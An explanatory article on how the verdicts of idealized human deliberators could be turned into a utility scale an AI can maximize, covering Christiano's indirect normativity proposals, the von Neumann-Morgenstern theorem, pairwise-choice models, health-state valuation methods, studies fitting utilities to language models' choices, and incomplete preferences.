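# Converting deliberators' verdicts into a utility scale an AI can maximize

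## What the deliberators hand over and what a maximizer needs

Indirect normativity is an approach to AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals their makers intend. Designers specify a process that would work out the right values, rather than writing those values into the system themselves, and tie the AI's goal to whatever the process would conclude. According to EA Forum's *Indirect normativity*, a typical version refers to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions.

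Writing an AI's utility function directly looks very hard. A utility function is a rule that gives each possible world a number. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, imagines a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness and so needs a utility function that tracks happiness. Nobody has one, and people care about much else, including justice, freedom and ecological balance (Bostrom's examples). This difficulty motivates the idea of leaving the job to people with more time and better tools than the programmer has.

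A deliberator is a human, real or predicted by the AI, whose considered judgment helps define the AI's goal. A verdict is a deliberator's conclusion, in any form, about how good a world is, and a world is a complete possible future that the AI could help bring about. Verdicts naturally take forms like "this future is much better than that one" or "neither is acceptable", but an AI that maximizes expected utility needs numbers it can weight by probability and add up. Some step has to turn the verdicts into these numbers, and the best-known proposals contain surprisingly little about how to do this.

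### A simulated human who returns a number

In April 2012, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published a mathematical version of the idea in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. He claimed that, to his knowledge, it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restriction, but he did not think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

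The definition has two ingredients, which readers discussed at length under Christiano's short summary, *Formalizing value extrapolation*. One is a mathematical description of a particular human brain, the model that a brute-force search would find to explain a set of brain scans. The other is an idealized computer with unlimited memory and running time. The definition gives the simulated human access to this computer. Christiano expected the person to begin by creating pleasant surroundings and a community of colleagues, who might be copies of the same person, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth. Together they take as long as they like to figure out what should be done, and the process then outputs a number. The AI's goal is to maximize that number.

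The AI reasons about what this process would output without ever running it, much as a mathematician can prove things about a quantity too large to compute. Christiano hoped that an AI as capable as a human could follow the definition as well as a human can, and would see, for instance, that the deliberators would object to torture. One reader doubted this, imagining a definition that contains only a cryptographic hash of the brain scans (a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the original) and begins with a brute-force search for the scans behind it. Humans would still be confident that the deliberators oppose torture, but an AI that cannot break the hash could not learn this from the definition alone. The reply in the thread was that the AI could use the models humans have of one another, or ask humans directly. Even if that works, the AI ends up with probabilities over what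 the process would return.

If a single number can guide the AI's actions, it is because the deliberators have an unlimited computer and can simulate the AI before they choose the number. They can watch it, including how it reasons about them, and return a high number if they approve of its conduct and a low one if they don't. The AI estimates what number to expect from each action and chooses the action with the highest estimate. Christiano hoped that the deliberators could steer the AI in detail this way, and even get it to replace itself with a different sort of agent.

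So the 2012 proposal leaves the conversion from verdicts to numbers to the deliberators, who have to decide how far below the best future a mediocre one should score. One reader pointed out that "utility function" normally means a mapping from states of the world to values, while Christiano used the term for a computation that takes no input and returns a single value. Another asked why a real number should be enough to express the values an AI has to compare, and did not want to build that assumption in so early. One reader restated the proposal with a value between 0 and 1, and the reply addressed a different point without commenting on the range. This is only weak evidence for a bounded scale, one with a highest and a lowest possible value.

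Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, an essay on a reference site for mathematics and AI alignment, uses the more familiar kind of object, a utility function U from worlds to real numbers. There, U(w) is how good the essay's narrator would judge world w to be after an idealized process of reflection, and the AI should take the action that maximizes the expected value of U. The definition sets no upper or lower bound on U.

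### A chain of delegates

Christiano returned to the problem nine years later with two colleagues at the Alignment Research Center. Their paper, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), is mainly about how to train an AI to report what it knows, including facts that no camera shows. In an appendix, they consider how such honest reports could be used. An AI might reliably answer plain questions about the consequences of its actions, such as whether a certain person is alive and has eaten. But "How good is this future?" is not a plain question, because the answer may depend on concepts that nobody has yet, for example if the future contains an alien form of life whose moral value is in doubt.

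Their proposal reaches the far future in short steps. In its simplest form, for a universe without chance, it goes like this:

1. A person today considers everyone she could delegate to in all the worlds that the AI is examining. Many of these people are versions of herself one day later. She questions the AI about what happened to each of them, and judges which she would rather delegate to *and by how much*. If the AI locks the door, say, tomorrow's version of her has eaten, and if it doesn't, she has missed a meal. She makes no attempt to work out the long-run consequences.
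2. She picks her favourite, H₁.
3. H₁ picks a favourite, H₂, from the same set of worlds and again by questioning the AI. Since H₁ lives in the future, the AI has to predict what H₁ would say.
4. H₂ picks H₃, and the chain continues for a long time, ideally through wiser and wiser people.
5. The AI chooses its action by predicting how much the final delegate, H_limit, would like it.

In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues call the split between choosing delegates and judging worlds a simplification, and say there should be a utility function at every stage. Each delegate would help pick worlds based on both who gets to judge next and how much the delegate likes what is happening in that world, and the predictions about both would become more refined along the way. This gives the AI something to act on before the chain ends. But the chain then produces a series of utility functions, and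 the sketch leaves open how to combine early ones with later ones.

Chance also complicates the steps, because nobody can then pick a single delegate, only a probability distribution over delegates. Each new distribution should maximize expected utility as evaluated by a delegate drawn at random from the previous one. This raises questions of aggregation that Christiano and colleagues call "not straightforward" but resolvable.

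Christiano gave up the earlier version for two reasons. The 2012 definition aimed to specify utility precisely, as code that would return its value if run for an extremely long time. His main worry was that an AI could be able to acquire power but unable to reason about such an abstract definition. A smaller worry was that its deliberators are hypothetical people in circumstances unlike anyone's, who may reach bad conclusions, or just different ones. The chain relies on predictions that ought to be easier: simple facts about people, and facts about the future that any AI seeking power would have to predict anyway. Its deliberators are people living in the real world under the AI's protection. Christiano also had a narrower purpose in 2021. He wanted to find out what sort of answers an AI would have to give for a scheme like this to work at all.

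The new version has troubles of its own, and some of them affect the scores. One critic observed that the chain could lead to a delegate in a world the AI considers very improbable, where it has had no cause to become good at predicting. Christiano replied that he had in mind delegates very similar to the people who will in fact exist. The same critic asked how anyone would extract an opinion about today's choice from H_limit, who is busy with a life of their own. Ideally, Christiano answered, each person says only what they want their own future to look like. But he doubted that the strong form of this could work. A delegate might realize that something in the past went wrong and keep quiet, because a different past would be one in which that delegate never existed. People might also look for signs that a possible future is *their* future and prefer it for that reason. A score from such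 a person would mix the quality of a world with a bonus for being the judge's own. (Christiano and colleagues do want the judge of a world to be someone outside it, mainly so that the AI gains nothing by making its inhabitants easy to please.)

The chain ends with a degree of liking, which gives more information than a ranking. Christiano and colleagues wanted this extra information from the start, as the words "by how much" in the first step show. They do not specify a unit or a zero point for the liking, or say whether it has a maximum.

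A later, similar proposal is QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval", from the research organization Orthogonal. A real person receives a question and writes an answer. The AI's goal is then defined using the answers this person would have given to other questions, so one real episode is enough to define any number of hypothetical ones. The reading list in Orthogonal's *the QACI alignment plan* treats QACI as a way to implement a long reflection (an extended period of careful thought before irreversible decisions) or coherent extrapolated volition, the older idea of acting on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. Orthogonal divides the work into building a formal goal that would lead to good worlds and designing an AI that takes a formal goal as input and returns actions that pursue it. "Formal goal" is a looser term than "utility function", and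 this outline doesn't specify whether the goal scores worlds or actions, or between what limits. Those details depend on the mathematics, which Leake and Persson set out in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, with what they believed were most of the critical details in place.

### Why a ranking is not enough

A ranking only puts worlds in order from best to worst, possibly with ties. If the AI knew the deliberators' ranking and exactly which world each action would lead to, it would need nothing more to choose an action that leads to the highest-ranked world it could reach. This is why the version of the chain for a universe without chance needs only "favourites".

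Real actions lead to different worlds with different probabilities. The expected utility of an action a is the average of the utilities of its possible results, each weighted by its probability:

$$EU(a) = \sum_w P(w \mid a)\,u(w)$$

A ranking of worlds doesn't by itself determine which gambles an AI should take. Suppose the deliberators rank three worlds as best, middling and worst, and the AI can choose either the middling world for certain or a gamble with an even chance of the best and the worst. If the best world scores 100 and the worst 0, the gamble is worth 50. The AI should therefore choose the middling world if it scores 70 but gamble if it scores 30, even though the ranking is the same in both cases.

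The AI also can't just invent scores that fit the ranking. Squaring scores of 100, 70 and 0 gives 10,000, 4,900 and 0, which leaves the order unchanged. But a 50-50 gamble between the best and worst worlds is now worth 5,000, slightly more than the 4,900 from getting the middle world for certain. An AI using the squared scores would therefore risk the worst world, though it would not have done so with the original scores.

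What the AI needs to know is where the middling world M lies between the best world B and the worst world W. That position is also the lowest chance of the best world at which the gamble is worth taking:

$$p^* = \frac{u(M) - u(W)}{u(B) - u(W)}$$

If M is 70, the gamble has to offer at least a 70% chance of the best world, and if M is 30, a 30% chance is enough. The formula contains only a ratio of differences, so adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, changes neither the ratio nor any choice between gambles. A scale that allows these changes is called an interval scale. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, but ratios of differences are meaningful. Celsius and Fahrenheit are everyday examples. Calling 20°C "twice as hot" as 10°C makes no sense, but a rise from 10°C to 30°C is twice a rise from 10°C to 20°C, and this remains true in Fahrenheit.

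A ranking is enough to settle some gambles. For example, a 60% chance of the best world and a 40% chance of the worst is better than an even chance of each, however much better the best world is. Yes-or-no verdicts are also easy to convert into utilities, since the AI can score approved worlds 1 and the others 0 and then maximize the probability of approval. But it would then choose a 99% chance of a barely acceptable world over a 98% chance of a wonderful one, which few deliberators would want.

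The AI still needs distances even if it can foresee every consequence, because it may be unsure what the deliberators would say. It would usually be unsure under both of Christiano's proposals. In the 2012 proposal, the AI can only reason about a computation it cannot run. In the other, Christiano and colleagues do not expect an AI to predict the thoughts of distant future humans "in any detail at all".

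Suppose plan X and plan Y each lead to a known world. The AI thinks there is a 60% chance that the deliberators would score X at 55 and Y at 50, and a 40% chance that they would score X at 10 and Y at 90. If it used only rankings, it would choose X, which probably ranks higher. But the expected scores are 37 for X and 66 for Y. The AI should choose Y, because X is likely to be slightly better but may well be far worse.

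This example makes a stronger demand than the gamble did. Multiply both scores in the first possibility by 20, so that X gets 1,100 and Y gets 1,000. Taken alone, that verdict is the same as before, because on an interval scale the unit is free. Yet the expected scores are now 664 for X and 636 for Y, and the AI switches to X. An interval scale for each possible verdict is therefore too little when the AI has to average over verdicts. The verdicts need a common unit as well, and nothing in any single one of them supplies it. (A common zero is unnecessary here: adding 1,000 to both scores in one possibility raises both plans equally.)

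### What any conversion has to settle

A designer who converts verdicts into numbers has to make a series of choices, including some they may make by default because they overlooked them.

- What to ask the deliberators for: ratings, comparisons between worlds, or choices between gambles, which fix an interval scale if they meet the consistency conditions of a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern.
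- What the AI should do with two worlds that a deliberator cannot rank even after long thought.
- Which reference worlds hold the scale in place when the worlds under judgment have almost nothing in common.
- Whether a deliberator's own doubts about ethics go into the score, or reach the AI separately as probabilities.
- Whether the distance between two scores stands for a difference in goodness alone, or also for the deliberator's dislike of taking chances.
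- How to combine deliberators who disagree, given that the unit of each one's scale is arbitrary.
- Whether the scale has a top and a bottom. Without them, a tiny chance of an enormous score can outweigh everything else.
- How far to trust the highest scores, when an AI that searches for high scores will also find the mistakes.

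## From judgments to numbers: ratings, comparisons and gambles

Suppose a deliberator has to score four worlds. In E, humanity goes extinct, and in F it flourishes for a very long time. M is a middling future with roughly today's mix of good and bad. G is better than F in ways she came to appreciate only after long reflection. She is sure that the order from best to worst is G, F, M, E. A designer who wants an interval scale from her can ask her to rate the worlds, to choose between gambles on them, or to make many simple choices between pairs. Each method relies on an assumption about how her answers relate to value that may be false.

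### Direct ratings

The simplest method is to ask deliberators to rate each world from 0 to 100. Christiano's 2012 proposal effectively does this, since its deliberators have to return a number. Ratings take little effort because each world needs only one answer and the deliberator doesn't have to think about probabilities.

An AI that averages ratings treats the step from 20 to 30 as worth the same as the step from 80 to 90, but asking people for ratings doesn't ensure that they use the scale this way. A deliberator might think that the value of a future is proportional to the number of people who flourish in it. She rates futures with a thousand, a million and a billion such people at 3, 6 and 9, which is sensible, but adds three points each time the value is multiplied by a thousand. Now the AI can either secure the million or take a gamble with a 1% chance of the billion and a 99% chance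 of the thousand. The gamble yields about ten million flourishing people on average, so by her own standard it is ten times as good as the million. But its average rating is 3.06, compared with 6 for the million, so the AI turns it down.

People also tend to spread their ratings across the available range and to rate each item relative to the others in the set. If the designer adds a few horrible worlds to the list, M's rating may rise even though M is no better. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) note in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* that language models also struggle to apply an absolute rating scale consistently, which is one reason researchers prefer to ask them to choose between two options.

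Christiano's deliberators can avoid this problem because they know how the AI will use their number. Before giving M a 70, they can ask themselves whether they would want the AI to swap M for a 71% chance of F and a 29% chance of E. But then the rating just records their answer to a question about gambles.

### Gambles and the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

In the early twentieth century, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto doubted that utility could be a number. If someone picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk, we learn only the order of their preferences. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the answer to Frank Ramsey, who pointed out in 1926 that choices under uncertainty reveal much more than an order. John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944.

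The method starts with two anchor worlds, reference worlds to which the designer gives fixed numbers. Let E be 0 and F be 1. The designer then offers the deliberator a choice between M for certain and a gamble that gives F with probability p and otherwise E, and varies p until she is indifferent. If this happens at 70%, then M must be worth as much as the gamble:

$$u(M) = 0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.7$$

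G lies above the top anchor, so no gamble on E and F can match it. Here the designer makes F the sure thing instead. Suppose the deliberator is indifferent between F and an even gamble on G and M. Then

$$1 = 0.5\,u(G) + 0.5 \times 0.7, \quad \text{so} \quad u(G) = 1.3$$

This uses the expected utility formula in reverse to infer her utilities from the gambles she would take. Von Neumann and Morgenstern found the conditions under which this works. A, B and C below can be worlds or gambles.

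- **Completeness.** She prefers A to B, or prefers B to A, or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C, and likewise for indifference.
- **Continuity.** If she prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble on A and C is better than B, and some other gamble on A and C is worse than B.
- **Independence.** She prefers A to B exactly when she prefers a gamble that gives A with some probability p (above zero) and otherwise C to a gamble that gives B with probability p and otherwise C.

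*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists a fifth condition, that a gamble whose prizes are further gambles is as good as a one-step gamble with the same final probabilities. Versions with four conditions usually include this in the definition of a gamble.

The theorem says that if, and only if, her preferences meet these conditions, there is a utility function u such that she prefers one gamble to another exactly when it has the higher expected utility. Moreover, u is unique up to a positive affine transformation: any other function v that does the same job has the form

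$$v(w) = a\,u(w) + b, \quad a > 0$$

Her choices between gambles therefore fix an interval scale.

The designer can also use the theorem to catch mistakes. If M is 0.7 and G is 1.3, the deliberator should be indifferent between F and a gamble with a 77% chance of G and otherwise E (1 divided by 1.3 is about 0.77). If she says 60% instead, that answer implies that G is 1.67, so she has to revise at least one of her answers, though the theorem doesn't determine which. A laboratory session with human subjects would end at this point, but deliberators with unlimited time can keep working until their answers are consistent.

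Deliberators will find this harder for worlds far above the anchors. If F is as good as a gamble with a 1% chance of some wonderful world and a 99% chance of E, that world scores 100. If the right figure is 0.5% instead of 1%, it scores 200. A difference of half a percentage point doubles the score, and few people have firm views about chances that small.

Some deliberators will not meet the conditions. Someone might prefer F to M and M to E, yet refuse to give up M for any gamble that carries even the slightest chance of extinction. This violates continuity, and since no value of p makes her indifferent, the method doesn't assign M a number. Anyone who cannot rank two worlds even after long thought violates completeness, a problem that later sections discuss. A deliberator who meets every condition may still ask for an 85% chance of F before she gives up M only because she dislikes taking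 chances. Her score for M then mixes how good M is with how she feels about risk.

### Many simple choices

Questions about gambles are hard to answer. "Which of these two worlds is better?" is much easier, but if the deliberator always answers consistently, a thousand such questions only produce a ranking. Using these comparisons to estimate how far apart the worlds are in value requires looking at her inconsistency. If she picks F over M nearly every time but wavers between F and G, then F and G may be closer in value than F and M.

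The Bradley-Terry model makes this precise. It gives each world x a score s(x) and assumes that the probability of choosing x over y depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s(x) - s(y))}}$$

A gap of 0 means a 50% chance of choosing x, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. A computer then searches for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Thurstone's model, which is older, tells a slightly different story. Each time someone considers a world, its value comes to mind with some random error, and she picks whichever value happens to be higher. If the errors follow a normal distribution and world x has average value μ(x) and spread σ(x), then

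$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x) - \mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x) + \sigma^2(y)}}\right)$$

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. In both models the zero is arbitrary, and the unit is set by the amount of noise.

These models have the advantage of making testable predictions. If someone chooses G over F 80% of the time and F over M 80% of the time, Bradley-Terry predicts that she chooses G over M 94% of the time. The models also work well with noisy answers. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that Bradley-Terry scores rank items more reliably than labels that a language model assigns directly.

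But how consistently people choose between two worlds depends on how easy the comparison is, which only sometimes tracks how much is at stake. Take F and a copy of F in which one person has a headache one afternoon. Everyone picks F every time. No finite gap gives a probability of 100%, so the model pushes the two worlds as far apart as the fitting procedure allows, although they barely differ. Someone may also waver between two utterly different civilizations because she has no idea how to compare them, and the model then treats them as nearly equal.

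A worse problem for deliberators is that the method needs random error to measure the distances between options, and long reflection is supposed to remove that error. A deliberator who has thought everything through gives the same answer each time, so her choices reveal only a ranking. The designer could recover the distances by adding gambles to the list of options, but then the gambles supply the information and the noise model is hardly needed.

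If the choices come from many people, inconsistency can also reflect disagreement among them. Companies that train chatbots on human comparisons usually pool choices from many people and fit a Bradley-Terry model to them, which is one way of combining verdicts.

### What happened when health economists tried it

Health economists have turned judgments into numbers for decades. To compare treatments, they multiply years of life by a score for the person's state of health, where full health is 1 and being dead is 0. They have three common ways to find the score.

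| Method | What the respondent does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | Chooses between living in the state for certain and a gamble with probability p of full health and otherwise immediate death | p at the point of indifference |
| Time trade-off | Chooses between 10 years in the state and x years in full health | x/10 at the point of indifference |
| Visual scale | Marks the state on a line, often drawn as a thermometer | Position of the mark relative to "dead" and "full health" |

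The standard gamble is the question about M with death in place of E. *A theoretical framework for TTO valuations and a taxonomy of TTO approaches* points out that the standard gamble rests on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, while the foundations of the other methods are less clear. Time trade-off assumes that every year counts the same. A respondent who cares less about distant years readily gives up the last few, which lowers the state's score even though the state is no worse. A respondent who dislikes gambling gives the state a higher score in a standard gamble. So it is no surprise that the three methods give different values for the same states.

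The best-known application is a UK study for the EQ-5D, a questionnaire that describes health in five respects, such as mobility and pain. *The episodic random utility model unifies time trade-off and discrete choice approaches* describes its design. In 1993, the University of York carried out 3,395 interviews. Each respondent ranked 15 health states, including full health and immediate death, placed them on a thermometer scale, and then valued the other 13 by time trade-off. The study covered 42 EQ-5D states and unconsciousness, and the researchers estimated values for the rest of the 243 possible states. About a third of these had values below zero, meaning worse than being dead. *A uniform Time Trade Off method for states better and worse than* notes that researchers in the Netherlands and the United States used the same protocol.

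States worse than death caused the most trouble. As the review *Time trade-off* explains, the ordinary question cannot produce negative scores because nobody can live a negative number of years. Interviewers therefore asked first whether 10 years in the state would be better or worse than dying at once. If the respondent said worse, they offered a different choice: immediate death, or 10 − x years in the state followed by x years in full health. At the point of indifference, the good years exactly make up for the bad ones:

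$$(10 - x)\,v + x = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad v = -\frac{x}{10 - x}$$

*Canadian Valuation of EQ-5D Health States* uses the same formula and measures answers in steps of three months. The most extreme answer, that it takes nine years and nine months of full health to make up for three months in the state, gives a raw score of −39. The UK scores had the same floor. The best possible score is 1, so one respondent at −39 cancels out 39 respondents at 1 when the scores are averaged.

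In both countries the researchers compressed the negative scores by replacing v with v/(1 − v), which turns −39 into −0.975 and −1 into −0.5. The new score simplifies to −x/10, the mirror image of the formula for states better than death. The transformation isn't affine, although this symmetry makes it look natural, because it compresses only the negative half of the scale and compresses the worst scores most. Suppose a respondent's raw score of −39 really is her utility. She would choose a gamble between full health and the terrible state over immediate death only if the chance of full health were at least 97.5%. Her compressed score implies that she would accept the gamble with a chance of about 49%.

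The raw scores weren't reliable either. The floor of −39 depends on the size of the time step used in the interviews, and one-month steps would have lowered it to −119. Researchers who compared several versions of time trade-off still found a few participants, under 5%, whose preferences were too extreme for any of them. It was reasonable to adjust such scores, but the choice of formula largely determined how much extreme suffering counts, and the respondents had no say in that choice.

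Later changes of method also mattered. Researchers in England valued a finer version of the questionnaire using both time trade-off and simple choices. Only 5.1% of states scored worse than death, compared with over a third in the earlier study, and the lowest score was −0.285. The questionnaire had also changed, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the method.

Another method, MACBETH, suits verdicts like "this future is much better than that one". It asks people to describe differences in words instead of numbers, and software then produces an interval scale if the descriptions are consistent. *Valuing health states* tried it on EQ-5D states, with death at 0 and full health at 1. Here too, the researchers compressed the scores below death to allow comparisons with other studies, but they noted that MACBETH users don't commonly do this. MACBETH is probably the closest existing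 tool for a deliberator who thinks in words. But it measures differences in how good things seem, so somebody would still have to check that she wants the AI to use those differences when deciding which gambles to take.

### Utilities fitted to language models' choices

The most ambitious recent attempts to fit utilities to simple choices use language models as respondents. These models are far from ideal deliberators, but they can answer hundreds of thousands of questions. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question 20 times, 10 times in each order, and fitted a Thurstone model to the answers, for which 8,965 of the possible pairs were enough.

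The fit was surprisingly good. For GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, the fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of choices on pairs not used in the fitting, compared with 50.3% for random answers. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A). The fit was generally better for more capable models.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the scores apply to gambles, which a Thurstone fit doesn't guarantee. They had models compare lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with other outcomes, and checked whether a lottery's fitted utility matched the average utility of its prizes. The mismatch shrank as models became more capable, but it didn't disappear. For language models at least, this is evidence that a scale built from simple choices can provide some information about gambles.

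Their most widely quoted result concerns exchange rates between lives in different countries. They fitted a curve of the form a ln(N) + b to the utility of saving N lives in each country, then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life. This number may be unreliable even if the ranking is right. Because the curve is logarithmic, adding a fixed amount of utility multiplies the number of lives, so a modest error in the fitted scores can become a large error in the exchange rate.

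A model that answers "A" regardless of the order of the options is also hard to interpret. GPT-4o did this when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but chose sensibly when the money went up to $10,000 or down to $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50-50 split, and this improved predictions across many models. But a 50-50 split can have other causes. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports near-even choices by one of Anthropic's Opus models on eight questions of taste, such as the name of a café, but the results did not show whether the model was indifferent or favoring one position.

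*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to compare values in the abstract and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". These answers made up between 48.2% and 100% of the total, depending on the model. Leaving them out made the remaining ranking agree better with what models chose in concrete dilemmas. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. So a good part of the data collected by forcing models to choose seems to be noise. A fitted utility also treats both answers as ties, although "depends" doesn't mean that the two values are equal.

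The original robustness tests varied features such as the language, the wording and the labels of the options, and the utilities changed little. Trhlik and colleagues instead varied the task, asking five models to make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The overall order of 50 outcomes barely changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. Saving lives stayed above receiving money, and receiving money above owing it. But on average 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two of the contexts. To compare distances, the researchers fixed "no change" at zero and took ratios of utilities. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. Ratios become unstable when one outcome's utility is close to zero, so the far larger shifts they report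 for some pairs are less informative. Still, the distances changed more than the overall order, and an expected utility maximizer's choices depend on those distances.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, prepared seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, ordered from worst to best, and had models compare every version with 30 other statements. A better version should never lose more often than a worse one. Averaged over 16 model configurations, this held across all seven versions in only 59.5% of cases. The test is strict, since with 20 trials per comparison a single changed answer can be enough to fail it. The models' choices did broadly follow the order from worst to best.

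Another of their results is more worrying for anyone who fits utilities. When models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. A Thurstone model fitted to those choices would place the versions far apart in utility. Yet when the versions were compared with the other statements, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the best version hardly more often than the worst, which suggests that their utilities are close. This looks like the headache problem again. Two versions of one thing are easy to compare, so the choice is nearly certain even when the difference matters little.

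Even a good fit doesn't show that a model cares about the outcomes. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities that predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then told models that a sponsor would fund an outcome if their essay or translation won a competition. Blind judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the work of models that had been urged to try hard 76.8% of the time. This is a problem for people who want to infer an AI's goals from fitted utilities, but it matters less for indirect normativity, where the AI needs the deliberators' verdicts and somebody else supplies the motivation.

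Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, give a reason for caution about having language models stand in for deliberators. They found that nine openly available models had stable preferences about flights, restaurants and consumer products, even when the researchers changed the prompts, but that the models disagreed widely with each other. The evidence is mixed, however, because Mazeika and colleagues had found that the utilities of more capable models converge.

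Mazeika and colleagues tried something close to the whole conversion. They simulated a citizens' assembly, with profiles drawn from US census data and six citizens voting on each question, and trained a small Llama model to reproduce the vote shares. On new questions, the model's agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. But this method turns a four-to-two vote into a 67% preference, so the model learns disagreement between citizens as if the options were close in value.

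### Armstrong's partial preferences

All these methods require someone to answer a question about whole outcomes. In his *Research Agenda v0.9* (2019), Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher then at Oxford, started instead from judgments people make constantly, when they imagine two situations that differ in one or two respects and feel that one is better. For example, someone might imagine catching a train or missing it, with everything else in the background. Armstrong calls such a judgment a partial preference. A person has an enormous number of them, many of them conflict, and each leaves out most of what a world contains.

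The agenda is a plan for combining them into a single utility function for that person. Roughly, it goes like this:

1. Identify the partial preferences in the mental models that the person actually uses.
2. Work out what the ingredients of those models correspond to in the real world, so that a preference about an imagined betrayal, say, applies to actual betrayals.
3. Weight the preferences by their strength and combine them.
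4. Let the person's meta-preferences, her preferences about her own preferences, adjust the result. If she wishes she were less jealous, her jealous preferences should count for less.

Armstrong wanted a result good enough to live with and did not expect it to be uniquely correct. In 2018, he and Sören Mindermann had argued that behaviour alone cannot reveal what someone wants, because the same behaviour fits both a person who pursues her goals competently and a person with the opposite goals who gets everything backwards. Something has to rule out the second reading, and Armstrong hoped that people's own mental models could do it.

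Armstrong's scheme gives the designer much of the work that indirect normativity leaves to the deliberator. Under indirect normativity, a deliberator settles the conflicts among her preferences over a long time and reports where she ended up. Armstrong's scheme settles them with rules, and although meta-preferences guide the rules, the designer has to write the first version. The scheme has the advantage of not depending on a long reflection that might go wrong, but it still faces the problem of units. A preference about trains and one about betrayal have no common measure, and how strongly someone feels about each is only a rough guide to how much it should count. Few of a person's partial preferences apply to a world unlike anything she has imagined, so that world's score depends mostly on how the rules extend them.

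## Worlds the deliberators cannot rank

Suppose a deliberator is comparing two very good futures. In Garden, ten billion people live on Earth in close communities and want little beyond them. In Stars, humanity's descendants fill the galaxy with science and art but hardly know their neighbours. After long thought, she concludes that neither future is better and that they are not equally good either. Her verdict violates completeness, the condition in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that requires her to prefer one future or be indifferent, so no single utility function can represent it.

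### Telling a gap from a tie

A designer may suspect that a deliberator finds the two worlds equal and is reluctant to say so. The designer can check by slightly improving one of them. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley gives the example of two pots that each hold ten dollars. Anyone who is indifferent between them will prefer the first pot once it holds eleven. But someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with an extra dollar. Thornley calls this lack of preference a preferential gap.

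Suppose Garden+ is Garden with one fewer painful disease, and the deliberator prefers it to Garden. If Garden and Stars were equally good, she would also have to prefer Garden+ to Stars. If she still has no preference between Garden+ and Stars, the two comparisons with Stars cannot both be scored as ties. Stars would need the same score as both Garden and Garden+, but Garden+ scores higher than Garden.

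The test detects a gap but doesn't explain it. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) describes two standard interpretations of a case in which someone compares a career as a clarinettist with a career in law. The person's preferences may be incomplete, or they may be indeterminate, so that it is unsettled what the person prefers. A more ordinary possibility is that the deliberator hasn't thought about the comparison for long enough.

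### A set of utility functions

Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that people may not always be able to decide which of two things they prefer. They suggested that utility might then need several dimensions, but did not work this out. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms and developed a theory without it. He looked for a single function that gives one gamble a higher expected utility than another whenever a person prefers the first to the second. (One of his theorems was false as first stated. Aumann (1964) showed that it holds if a finite number of functions define the preferences, or if a continuity condition is strengthened.) Such a function also gives scores to Garden and Stars, so the scores don't show that she had no verdict about them.

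Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, keep the gaps by using a set of utility functions U instead of one. For any gambles A and B,

$$A \succsim B \quad \text{if and only if} \quad E_A[u] \ge E_B[u] \ \text{ for every } u \in U$$

where the symbol on the left means "at least as good as" and E is the expected utility of a gamble. A is better than B if every function ranks A at least as high and at least one ranks it higher. If the functions disagree, she has a gap. The theorem guarantees such a set for anyone whose preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a slightly strengthened form of continuity. It also requires a technical condition on the possible outcomes, which any finite list of worlds meets.

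Suppose two functions represent our deliberator, one giving more weight to community and the other to discovery. Blend is a future with a moderate amount of both.

| World | Community function | Discovery function |
|---|---|---|
| Garden | 80 | 50 |
| Garden+ | 81 | 51 |
| Stars | 60 | 90 |
| Blend | 65 | 65 |
| Middling | 40 | 30 |

Both functions rank every other world above Middling and Garden+ above Garden. They rank Garden and Stars differently, and a one-point improvement to Garden doesn't change that. To make Garden better than Stars, the designer would have to raise Garden's discovery score by 40 points.

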